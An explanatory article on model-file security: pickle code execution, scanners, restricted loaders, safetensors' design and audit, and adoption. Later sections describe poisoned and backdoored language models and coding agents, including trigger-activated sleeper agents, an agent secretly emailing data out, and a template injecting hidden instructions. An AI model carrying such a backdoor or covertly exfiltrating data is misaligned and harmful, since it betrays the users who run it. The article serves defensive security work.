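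A programmer can stop Python from loading any functions or classes when it opens a pickle file, or allow only a few approved ones. If all are blocked, Python can still load lists, text and ordinary numbers, but not a fraction such as 3/4, which needs its own class. Python's documentation suggests simpler formats such as JSON for untrusted data, but JSON normally holds only basic data types.

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 252 harmless pickled models made with 16 code libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. For each library, the models called at least two different functions while loading. A loader that refused all function calls would therefore be useless for much of what people want to open. Refusing calls by default would also break Python's guarantee that new versions can read old pickles.

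### How models came to be pickled

Most people who build models use Python, which includes pickle. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, uses pickle by default to save files, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains. With one line of code, a researcher can save the weights, the training settings and almost anything else in the program's memory. This is convenient and reasonably safe for someone reopening their own file, but much less safe when people exchange files with strangers.

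A PyTorch file is a zip archive that normally stores the weights as raw numbers, next to a small pickle that describes how to arrange them. In a 64-gigabyte model, nearly all of the file is harmless, but the loader has to follow the pickle's instructions to interpret the raw numbers.

A file's name often doesn't show that opening it can run code. Casey and colleagues point out that two other Python formats, Joblib and Dill, extend pickle and share its weakness. PyTorch files usually end in ".pt" or ".pth", so a newcomer can't tell from the name that there is a pickle inside.

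PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

In a post about its work with the security firm Wiz, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle files from its hub, ignore them or look for a middle way. It chose to keep accepting them, scan them and put warnings on risky ones, while promoting safetensors as a replacement. It complained that large technology and security firms had mostly been silent about solutions, and it did not rule out dropping pickle altogether.

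Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, of which there were 16,661 in March 2025, and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. That total exaggerates how much people rely on pickle, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors copies, and the figures don't include which copy people opened. The other 400 million or so are better evidence of reliance on pickle, because they were from repositories without safetensors copies.

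Developers of large language models have mostly moved from pickle to safetensors. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in the safetensors format. But some people who published fine-tuned versions of these models included a pickle containing their training settings, so a repository may contain a pickle even when its weights are in a safe format.

### What attackers have put in model files

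Researchers have found pickled models on Hugging Face that collect details about the victim's machine or steal passwords and other credentials. Others open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in one year. They gathered 82 malicious examples for their own tests, all found on Hugging Face by two earlier scanning projects. That is a tiny number on a hub with millions of models, but the full count could be higher because scanning projects find only the malicious files their scanners recognise.

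An attacker inside a company can plant a malicious model file without using a public hub. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement of PyTorch's new loading rules, cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked training runs on large computing clusters, partly by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. Engineers routinely open checkpoints to resume training, and they have little reason to suspect files from their own organisation.

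Companies that open other people's models on their own computers are exposed as well. Wiz's researchers used pickle to run their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, in an area meant to keep users' programs isolated. Hugging Face says it has fixed the problems they found.

### Scanners and their false alarms

People who still have to open pickles can use two kinds of tool. A scanner examines a file and warns if it looks dangerous. A restricted loader opens the file but stops it from using functions that are not on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested two of each on their 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, which were the 82 from Hugging Face and two they had made themselves:

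| Tool | Kind | Malicious files caught or blocked | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

ModelScan reads a pickle's instructions without running them and checks for functions on a blocklist. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues built, loads the file and monitors what it does. Both depend on a predefined list of what counts as dangerous, and no such list can cover every function a file might use. Some malicious files have passed scanners, and The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face helped develop.

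The real miss rates could be higher than those in the table. Nearly all the malicious files in the test had already been found by some scanner, so the test provides little evidence about malicious files that no scanner has recognised yet.

False alarms are a problem because most models are harmless. ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless models. If a hub scanned 10,000 files and ten were malicious, ModelScan would catch about nine of them but also flag about 630 harmless files. About one warning in 70 would be real, and people who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

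Checking a warning properly takes a lot of work. For example, Hugging Face's scanner marks as suspicious some of the functions used by a model that picks out names in English text. The model was made with the flair code library and has been downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues concluded that it was harmless, but only after going through the file's operations by hand and comparing them with flair's source code. Few users would do this, and many would not know how.

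### Weights-only loading

In weights-only mode, PyTorch replaces the usual pickle interpreter with one that cannot import new code. This interpreter can use only a short list of permitted functions and classes, mainly those needed to rebuild a table of named weights. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

This is a better starting point than a list of forbidden functions, because it automatically blocks any function that nobody has thought about. PyTorch introduced the mode in 2022 but left it off by default. PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025.

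Weights-only mode has had serious flaws of its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's software vulnerability database, describes one that let a malicious file run commands even with the mode on. GitHub rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, so people who had turned on the mode for safety in those versions did not have the protection they expected. Version 2.6 fixed it in January 2025, before the database published the flaw in April.

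A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a malicious file loaded in weights-only mode could corrupt memory and might then run code. The flaw affected PyTorch versions before 2.10, including those in which the mode was already the default. PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that the mode does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program that opens it.

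Weights-only loading also rejects many harmless files. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used something not on PyTorch's list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The missing items were often ordinary parts of well-known code libraries, such as NumPy, which Python programmers use for arrays of numbers.

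When PyTorch rejects a file, the user can add the missing functions to the permitted list or turn off weights-only mode. The error message lists both options, with a warning to use them only if the user trusts the source. Turning the mode off is easier, and some libraries do it in their own code. The flair library turns it off to load its own models, so flair users still open pickles without the protection, even with the latest version of PyTorch.

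A user can set an option that forces weights-only loading everywhere, even if a library has turned it off. The flair models would then fail to load.

### A separate list for each code library

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to reject fewer harmless models by making a different list for each code library. The user says what class of model the file should contain, and PickleBall works out what the file may do:

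1. It reads the library's source code and finds the functions and classes needed to rebuild an object of the expected class.
2. It finds the other kinds of object that such a model can contain and repeats the search for each of them, until nothing new turns up.
3. It opens the file with a modified interpreter that allows only what it found.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may fetch and what it may call, because rebuilding an object often requires a class's name but doesn't require calling any function from the file. For *sentence_transformers*, a popular library for comparing texts, a file can fetch 1,087 items but call only 61. Preparing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library. Checking them added a median of 1.75% to a model's loading time.

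When a file names something unexpected, the tool puts an inert placeholder in the object and carries on. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This helps with pickles that contain leftovers from training, such as settings that aren't needed to run the finished model.

In the test, PickleBall successfully loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, or 79.8%. Kellas and colleagues counted a success only if the model also gave the same answer as it did when loaded normally. Weights-only loading succeeded on 157 models, or 62.3%.

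All of PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading came from four code libraries. Two are for recognising objects in images, one is for text and one is for audio. Weights-only loading rejected all 95 of these libraries' models, while PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall did slightly worse with a fifth library, failing on two models that weights-only loading could open.

The improvement would probably be smaller in everyday use. Weights-only loading rejected 37.7% of the harmless models in this test, but it had trouble with only 15.4% of the repositories in the broader survey. More than half of the rejected models came from a single image library. PickleBall also needed manual changes to the source code of five of the 16 libraries before it could analyse them properly.

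PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but none were designed to evade it. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, although they had not seen anyone do so. PickleBall also relies on the code library being trustworthy, because it derives the list of permitted functions from the library's source code.

All of these tools can fail, so it also matters which machine opens the file. Hugging Face advises users to test models in a virtual environment, separate from the systems they depend on. A malicious file that runs there can do little damage if the environment contains no passwords or private data and has no access to the rest of the network.

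## How safetensors prevents code execution

A safetensors file contains a description of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. The program that opens it only has to put the numbers in the right places, so it needs no interpreter. Weights-only loading and PickleBall, by contrast, both keep pickle's interpreter and restrict what it can do.

Hugging Face published the first version of safetensors in September 2022. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it explains that the risk of running malicious code was acceptable when machine learning was a young field, but not once model sharing became central to it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adds in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that security specialists knew that pickle was dangerous, but many people who worked on models did not.

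### The formats Hugging Face rejected

Programmers call an array of numbers a tensor, and a model's weights are a collection of tensors. Hugging Face wanted a format that would store tensors without code, load quickly, and let a program fetch one tensor without reading the whole file. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's software library, gives these reasons for not using an existing format:

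| Format | Used by | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | PyTorch | It can run any code |
| HDF5 | Older versions of Keras and TensorFlow | Its software has had memory errors and is about 210,000 lines long |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow | It is specific to TensorFlow |
| MessagePack | Flax | A program may have to read most of the file to find one tensor |
| Protocol Buffers | ONNX | Files cannot exceed 2 gigabytes |
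| Cap'n Proto | General data | It has no direct support for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions |
| NumPy's npz | NumPy | It lacks bfloat16, a number type common in large models, and is vulnerable to zip bombs |
| Arrow | General data | It lacks bfloat16 |

A zip bomb is a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size when a program opens it.

Security was the reason for rejecting pickle, but most of the other objections concern size, speed or number types. A 2-gigabyte limit, for example, rules out storing a 64-gigabyte model in one file. The limit was still a problem in 2024, when *Transposing tensor files* (mmapped.blog) described having to keep the weights of ONNX models in separate files and examined safetensors as a way to do so.

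HDF5 came closest to meeting the requirements, and Hugging Face calls it "a great fit otherwise" in the documentation. At the time of the comparison, the safetensors library had only about 400 lines of code, so one person could read all of it. Hugging Face admits that its comparison is "very personal and probably biased".

### Inside an 89-byte file

Every safetensors file has three parts: the length of the header, the header, and the numbers. The header uses JSON, a text format that pairs names with values.

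Suppose a file holds one tensor named "w", with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in its first row and 4, 5 and 6 in its second. Its header, written without spaces, is 57 characters long:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

"F32" means that each number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes. The shape is two rows by three columns, so the data takes up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The offsets show that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 24. The whole file looks like this:

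| Bytes | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8 | The number 57, which is the length of the header |
| 8 to 64 | 57 | The header |
| 65 to 88 | 24 | The numbers 1 to 6, one row after the other |

The file is 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes long. The program that writes it may also pad the header with trailing spaces. Seven spaces would bring the header to 64 bytes and the file to 96, so the data would start at a multiple of eight bytes, which suits many processors.

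A program can calculate where any number in this tensor begins. If it counts rows and columns from zero:

position = 8 + header length + start of tensor + 4 × (3 × row + column)

The number 4 is in row 1 and column 0, so it begins at byte 8 + 57 + 0 + 12 = 77.

The offsets count from the start of the data rather than the start of the file, so programs have to add the header's length each time. According to mmapped.blog, the offsets work this way because positions counted from the start of the file would depend on the header's length, which itself depends on how many digits the positions have.

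### Why loading cannot call a function

To rebuild the tensor, a loader does the following:

1. It reads the first eight bytes and gets the number 57.
2. It reads the next 57 bytes as JSON.
3. It looks up "F32" in its own fixed list of number types and finds that each number takes four bytes.
4. It multiplies the shape by the number size and checks that the result matches the offsets.
5. It checks that the tensors fill the rest of the file exactly.
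6. It makes a two-by-three array from the 24 bytes and labels it "w".

None of these steps uses text from the file to look up a function, whereas pickle had to do so to rebuild the fraction 3/4. If an attacker replaced "w" with the name of a dangerous function, the loader would return an ordinary array with that name. If the attacker replaced "F32" instead, the loader would not find the function's name in its list and would stop. Even if the 24 bytes of data contained part of a virus, the loader would treat them as six numbers.

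The drawback is that safetensors can store very few kinds of data. It cannot save a fraction, an open file or the structure of a neural network, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else.

A format can use JSON and still be unsafe. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, newer formats avoid pickle's problem either by storing only weights or by describing a whole model as data instead of code. Digregorio and colleagues tested two formats that describe whole models in JSON, one for the framework Keras and the other from Skops, a library for sharing simpler models. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a malicious file run code. Some worked even with Keras's "safe mode" turned on.

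These loaders use names in the file to find the code that turns descriptions into working parts of a model. Developers can restrict which names a loader accepts, and the Keras and Skops developers fixed the flaws by tightening those restrictions. But Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it did not consider Keras's safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. Safetensors avoids the risk of errors in a list of permitted code because it has no such list.

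### What each rule prevents

Even a file without code can exhaust the computer's memory or be interpreted differently by different programs. The safetensors specification has several rules to prevent these problems.

The header can be at most 100 megabytes. Its length is stored in eight bytes, which can express a value of up to about 18 billion gigabytes. Without the limit, someone could publish a file with a header so large that a loader might run out of memory while reading the JSON. The limit leaves plenty of room for real models. If each tensor's entry takes 100 bytes, the header can describe a million tensors.

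Safetensors does not allow tensors to overlap. Each byte belongs to only one tensor, so loading the tensors should never take more memory than the size of the file. Without this rule, a file could contain one gigabyte of numbers and 1,000 header entries that all pointed to them, and a loader that copied each tensor separately would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory.

**A safetensors file can't contain gaps or leftover bytes.** Hugging Face introduced this rule to prevent polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. It also removes a hiding place for malware. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of the models, a Windows program for controlling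 the victim's computer was hidden after the last tensor.

Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything in that position, so the models loaded normally. The hidden program did not start by itself, so the attackers also had to persuade users to run a command. Düzgün notes that a safetensors loader would reject a file with such an addition. Attackers could still hide data in the weights, as researchers demonstrated in 2021. The number of victims is uncertain because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

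Two tensors cannot have the same name. If a header contained two different entries for "w", one program might load the first and another the second, so people who thought they were using the same model would have different weights.

The header can include optional metadata, such as a licence or description, but each entry must be a name paired with a text value. This rules out nested structures, so a program that displays the metadata has less to interpret. A careless program could still treat the text as an instruction, but the safetensors loader doesn't.

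GGUF shows that a format can be robust without all of these rules. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic tool fed altered GGUF files to a loader more than 12 million times in 24 hours. The test found no crashes or memory errors, and the loader rejected every deliberately malformed file. The paper cautions that a finite test cannot rule out undiscovered flaws. The malware that Düzgün found did not exploit that kind of flaw, since the loaders treated the files as valid.

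### Loading only the parts needed

The header also makes safetensors fast because it records where every tensor is, so a program that has read it can go straight to the tensors it needs. This is called lazy loading, and it is especially useful for large models, which are often spread across several processors.

Suppose eight processors share a 64-gigabyte model equally. If each processor's program had to read the whole file, the programs would read 512 gigabytes in total. With lazy loading, each reads only its own 8 gigabytes. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

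Safetensors can also use memory mapping, in which the operating system treats a file on disk as if it were already in memory and reads each part when a program uses it. This avoids an extra copy that PyTorch made when loading a model onto a CPU. EleutherAI put the speedup at around 100 times. For GPUs, Hugging Face says only that loading is at least as fast as with PyTorch's own format, because the data has to be copied to the GPU in either case.

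These comparisons date from the format's early years, and the gap may be smaller now. PyTorch also offers memory mapping for its own files, although users have to turn it on.

Writing a safetensors file is less convenient because a program has to work out the size of every tensor before it can write the header, and adding a tensor later can mean rewriting the whole file. mmapped.blog suggests putting the header at the end to avoid both problems. These problems hardly matter for published models, since a developer writes the file once and others may load it millions of times.

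### What the 2023 audit found

Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged an outside review. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits each spent a week on the library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings. It rates none as high severity, three as medium, three as low, three as informational and one as undetermined.

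One medium-severity finding was that an attacker could create a polyglot, a file that is valid in more than one format. The library checked that each tensor began where the last one ended, but not that the final tensor ended where the file did, so it accepted files with extra data at the end. To demonstrate polyglots, the auditors made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive, which contained four safetensors polyglots.

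A polyglot file, which is valid in more than one format, can do harm without executing code. A company might test a file as a safetensors model, find nothing wrong, and then run it with software that reads it as a backdoored Keras model. Comparing hashes or checking a signature would not help, because the bytes are identical in both cases.

Another medium-severity finding was an integer overflow. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of digits, so a result that is too large can lose its leading digits. With three digits, 40 × 50 comes out as 000 instead of 2,000. A file could therefore list an impossibly large shape for a tensor, the library would calculate a much smaller size, and the program might crash when it used the tensor.

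The last medium-severity finding was that the library had too few tests with malicious files. The tests ran over 87% of the code, but mostly with valid input.

The auditors gave the library their top rating for memory safety. Hugging Face wrote it in Rust, a language designed to prevent many kinds of memory error. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe", but the core library had none and the part that connects it to Python had very few. However, the auditors rated the library's arithmetic, checks on incoming data and documentation as weak.

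EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to code execution, under a headline that called safetensors "safe". The audit provides better support for calling the format safe than for calling all the software around it safe. The finding of undetermined severity was that the script for converting old PyTorch files could run malicious code, because it had to open a pickle first. EleutherAI also acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The review took two person-weeks, which is short even for a small library.

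### Which advice Hugging Face followed

Trail of Bits checked the repairs in April 2023 and considered nine of the ten findings resolved. For three of the nine, the remedy was better documentation or a warning, not a change to how the software handled files. The auditors had also made broader recommendations about the format:

| Advice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Refuse files with extra data after the last tensor | Hugging Face added the check |
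| Detect sizes that are too large to calculate | Hugging Face added the check |
| Test the library with more malicious files | Hugging Face added tests |
| Forbid duplicate names in the specification | Hugging Face added the rule |
| Refuse tensors that contain no numbers | Hugging Face did so, then reversed the change because PyTorch produces such tensors |
| Add a file signature and a version number | The format still has neither |
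| Replace JSON in a future version | The header still uses JSON |

The objection to JSON is that its standards leave some details open. When a name appears twice, Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry, while a popular alternative parser for Go keeps the first. Hugging Face's own safetensors loader rejects the file, but Dahlgren and colleagues found that an independent loader accepted duplicates without a warning. JSON parsers have also differed in how they handle very large numbers and unusual characters.

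The written rule helps only if other developers follow it, and Hugging Face concedes that "not all parsers may respect this". A custom binary header would leave less room for interpretation, but it would make existing files incompatible with the new version, and people could no longer read the header in a text editor.

The file signature in this advice is a fixed sequence of bytes at the start of a file that identifies its format, not a digital signature that a publisher uses to vouch for a model. A safetensors file starts instead with the length of its header, which varies from file to file. The auditors wanted a signature partly as further protection against polyglots.

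A version number would let an old loader recognize a newer kind of file. Dahlgren and colleagues urged Hugging Face to add one, along with an identifying marker, before the format spread further, because such changes get harder as more software depends on the current layout. In November 2024, mmapped.blog still listed both among the things its proposed alternative would add. A version number may become more necessary because Hugging Face plans to support more types of compressed weights.

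### How safetensors became the default

Much of the early adoption of safetensors came from automatic conversion. Hugging Face built a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and asks the repository's owner to accept the new file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. It found 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% of which came from the conversion tool.

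Owners had accepted only 13.9% of the tool's roughly 43,600 requests across Hugging Face, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Some owners wanted to check that the converted model behaved like the original, and a few reported files that would not load or gave worse results. Others were more interested in speed than security, including one developer who told a sceptic that the main point was faster loading.

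Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors kept their old PyTorch pickle files. Keeping them avoids breaking software that expects the old format, but if somebody replaced one with a malicious file, it could run code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, loads the safetensors copy by default when both are present.

The study's sample included only older repositories, so it provides little evidence about models that developers published in safetensors from the start. By April 2026, Hugging Face described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its hub, and tens of thousands of models used it.

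That month Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, without changing the file format. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work, but other contributors can become maintainers through a published process.

The transfer became more significant in September, when NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the hub will remain open to the whole industry. The format's independence does not depend on that promise alone, because the Linux Foundation already held the safetensors trademark and code.

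A safetensors file does not contain a model's architecture, so the format cannot make the code that defines the architecture any safer. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that the move "minimizes security risks associated with model architectures and execution".

Hugging Face and the PyTorch team plan to let users save models as safetensors files from within PyTorch. PyTorch has been able to open these files with its ordinary loading command, without a separate library, since version 2.13, released in July 2026. It labels this feature unstable, meaning that the details may change. The ordinary saving command has not changed, so researchers who don't choose another format will still create pickles.

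### Vulnerabilities since the audit

Snyk, which tracks software flaws, listed no direct vulnerabilities in the safetensors package in June 2026. Over the same period, PyTorch's weights-only loading had two serious vulnerabilities, and OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives the more recent one a severity of 8.8 out of 10. This difference is expected because a restricted pickle loader still has to carry out instructions from the file.

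Safetensors is small, its code is public, and attackers have had good reason to look for a weakness in the most common format on the largest model hub. Its clean vulnerability record is therefore better evidence of security than the same record would be for obscure software. The record does not prove that the library has no flaws, because a vulnerability database includes only what people have found and reported.

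*Vulnerability Report*, posted by a user on Hugging Face, argues that a safetensors header within the 100-megabyte limit can still slow a loader badly. The report does not describe a way to run code.

The library has also had few major changes. In 2023 EleutherAI expected a version 1.0 "in the near future", but a package index at CERN lists releases only up to 0.8.0. Developers often use version numbers below 1.0 for unfinished software, although the safetensors file layout has stayed almost the same since 2022.

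A more serious flaw in Transformers allowed a malicious configuration file to run code when someone loaded a model with the standard command, even with the recommended security setting on (SC Media, *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*). The configuration is separate from the weights, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented the attack.

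## What a safe file format leaves open

Safetensors guarantees that parsing the weights file, which means turning its bytes into named arrays, runs no code supplied by the file. The guarantee ends once the arrays are in memory and a program starts calculating with them, and it does not cover other files in the repository. It also assumes a correctly written loader, because a memory error in the loader could in principle let a malformed file run code.

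A safe file format doesn't make the model safe, though people often say that "a safetensors model is safe". The model may still behave badly, it usually comes with other files, and someone may have converted it from an older format.

### A backdoor made of ordinary numbers

A clean model and a backdoored copy can have identical headers and file sizes because they differ only in the values of their weights. The loader checks that each tensor has the right number of bytes, but it can't check whether the weights contain a backdoor.

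Numbers can weaken security without containing any code. Origin, a security company, gives the example of Juniper's firewalls. In 2012 somebody replaced a single constant in the firewalls' software and gave themselves a way to eavesdrop by exploiting a weakness in a published standard. A model contains billions of numbers that its users cannot interpret.

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear tested how much effort it takes to tamper with a model's weights, and poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test in more detail. Paxton-Fear first used further training to change the model's coding style, and the model kept the new style even when she told it to go back to the old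 one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared when the model was given new requests and unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

Ten examples is fewer than any fine-tuning threshold other researchers have measured; those range from about 15 to about 1,000. But Antipov says only that the flaw appeared regularly, without giving a success rate or mentioning a trigger. If the model writes flawed code for all kinds of request, a developer who runs ordinary security checks has a good chance of noticing.

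Malicious behavior is much less likely to be discovered if it appears only under a narrow condition. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test on five open-weight models with different architectures. A researcher fine-tuned each one to add potentially malicious code when a user asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That code appeared in 100% of the kernel changes, while the models behaved normally on every other task in the test. A company that tried one of these models on its website code would have had no reason to suspect anything.

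None of these demonstrations involved a poisoned model found in circulation. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. Semgrep, a software security company, wants independent auditors and provenance standards for models. Paxton-Fear is a security advocate at Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), so her test is not independent support for the company's position.

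flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it never reaches people who have fixed their download to the original release. This is a good answer to the demonstrations by Paxton-Fear and AISLE, which both altered models that already existed. It does not help people who want a fine-tuned model, because its hash is supposed to differ from the original's. Nor does it help if the original developer trained on poisoned data.

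Another objection in the reply is that having the weights makes detection easier. Its evidence is Anthropic's probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They scored above 99% on AUROC, which is how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. But Anthropic was testing its own sleeper agents and already understood their backdoors, an advantage an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not have.

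### When an agent acts on the output

Backdoors are more dangerous in models that can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, examined attacks on the post-training of coding agents. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead to malicious activity, including remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on someone else's machine. Distributing the checkpoint as a safetensors file would not remove this danger, because the attack depends on what the model has learned. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow had already reported in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that attackers could easily plant hidden backdoors in agents.

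Two days before *Trained to betray*, Microsoft announced a separate study in which researchers edited a finished model directly. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units inside a network, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the altered agent runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears, and that the technique requires no retraining. Curation cannot prevent this attack because it uses no training data.

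Microsoft also found that the most capable agents available could detect the edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. That could be a useful defence when the user has no trusted original to compare against. It may work less well on poisoned checkpoints, since fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights and may not leave such conspicuous anomalies.

An agent that runs commands brings back much of the danger that safetensors removed:

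1. The loader puts the weights into memory without running any code from the file.
2. The agent's software gives the model some text that contains the trigger.
3. The weights make the attacker's command a likely output.
4. The agent's software treats the output as a command and runs it with whatever permissions the agent has.

Whoever prepared the weights has now chosen what runs on the user's computer, just as the author of a malicious pickle can. A scanner that looks for malicious code will not find any in the weights, however. The two attacks also differ in ways that matter for defence:

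| | Malicious pickle | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|
| When the attack starts | When a program opens the file | When the trigger appears, perhaps months later |
| What carries it out | Pickle's interpreter | The agent's own tools |
| How reliable it is | Usually works every time if the loader allows it | Varies with the model, the trigger and the request |
| Where software can block it | Before or during loading | Before each action |

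Hu and colleagues advise checking an agent's actions before they take effect. These checks have to cover more than commands, because an agent can do harm with other tools. Antipov describes a model built by David Kaplan of Origin that stole data during drug-development work by sending it through an email tool, without alerting the user. An agent should have an email tool only if it needs one, and it should ask before writing to a new address.

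A coding assistant can cause similar harm even if it has no permission to run anything. If a programmer puts its flawed code into a product, that code will run on the customers' computers. The programmer's employer therefore needs to review the assistant's code as carefully as a stranger's.

### Code, settings and templates

A repository usually holds several files besides the weights. Python code is the most dangerous because it can do anything the user's own programs can do. A safetensors file does not contain the code for a model's architecture. The Transformers library has this code built in for common architectures, but if a model's architecture is unusual, its publisher can add Python files to the repository and name them in the configuration file.

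The Transformers library is designed to run a model's custom code only if the user approves, normally by turning on an option called *trust_remote_code*. This approval covers all of that code at once. Users can read the code first, but a model with a new architecture may need hundreds of lines of it, and refusing often means not using the model at all.

Some loaders have run custom code without approval. CVE-2026-22807 affected vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers. According to the security company Aviatrix, versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.9 could run code from a model's repository even when *trust_remote_code* was off. Version 0.14.0 fixed this. Before the fix, an operator could have chosen a model with safetensors weights, refused all custom code, and still run an attacker's program. The configuration-file flaw in Transformers had the same effect.

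Approved code can also change later. Unless the user specifies a version, Transformers fetches whatever the publisher currently offers, which may differ from the code the user read. The publisher can change too. Hive Security explains that when a user deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload poisoned versions of models that people used to trust. Unit 42 named this problem "model namespace reuse". Specifying the exact version protects against both changes, as long as that version was harmless.

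Custom code can do damage long after the model has loaded. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on private records, malicious code in the model's repository could make it memorise secrets from those records. Disconnecting the training computer from the internet would not fully solve this, because the finished model would still contain the secrets when it left that computer.

The configuration file also contains settings such as the number of layers. These settings are not executable code, but a wrong value can stop the model from loading or make its output worse. Other settings affect how the model chooses each token, so changing them can make its answers more erratic even if the weights stay the same.

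A chat template affects the model's behaviour more directly. A language model's input is one continuous piece of text, so software has to combine the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies. The template specifies how to combine them, including which markers show where each message begins. Templates can contain conditions and loops, which makes them small programs. The Transformers library runs them in a restricted environment meant to stop them from accessing the rest of the computer.

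Even a template that stays inside that environment can steer the model. Suppose someone republishes a popular model with a template that adds "Recommend Acme laptops" to every conversation. The weights and their hash would match the original developer's, and a backdoor scanner that examined only the weights would find nothing. The user would normally not see the added sentence. Because templates can contain conditions, the template could also add the sentence only to conversations about computers, making the model behave much as if it had a backdoor.

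Templates are much easier to check than weights. A template is text, usually short enough to read in a few minutes, and software can compare it with the original developer's version. A signature also protects the template, but only if the signature covers every file in the repository, as CoSAI recommends.

### Attacks on the conversion service

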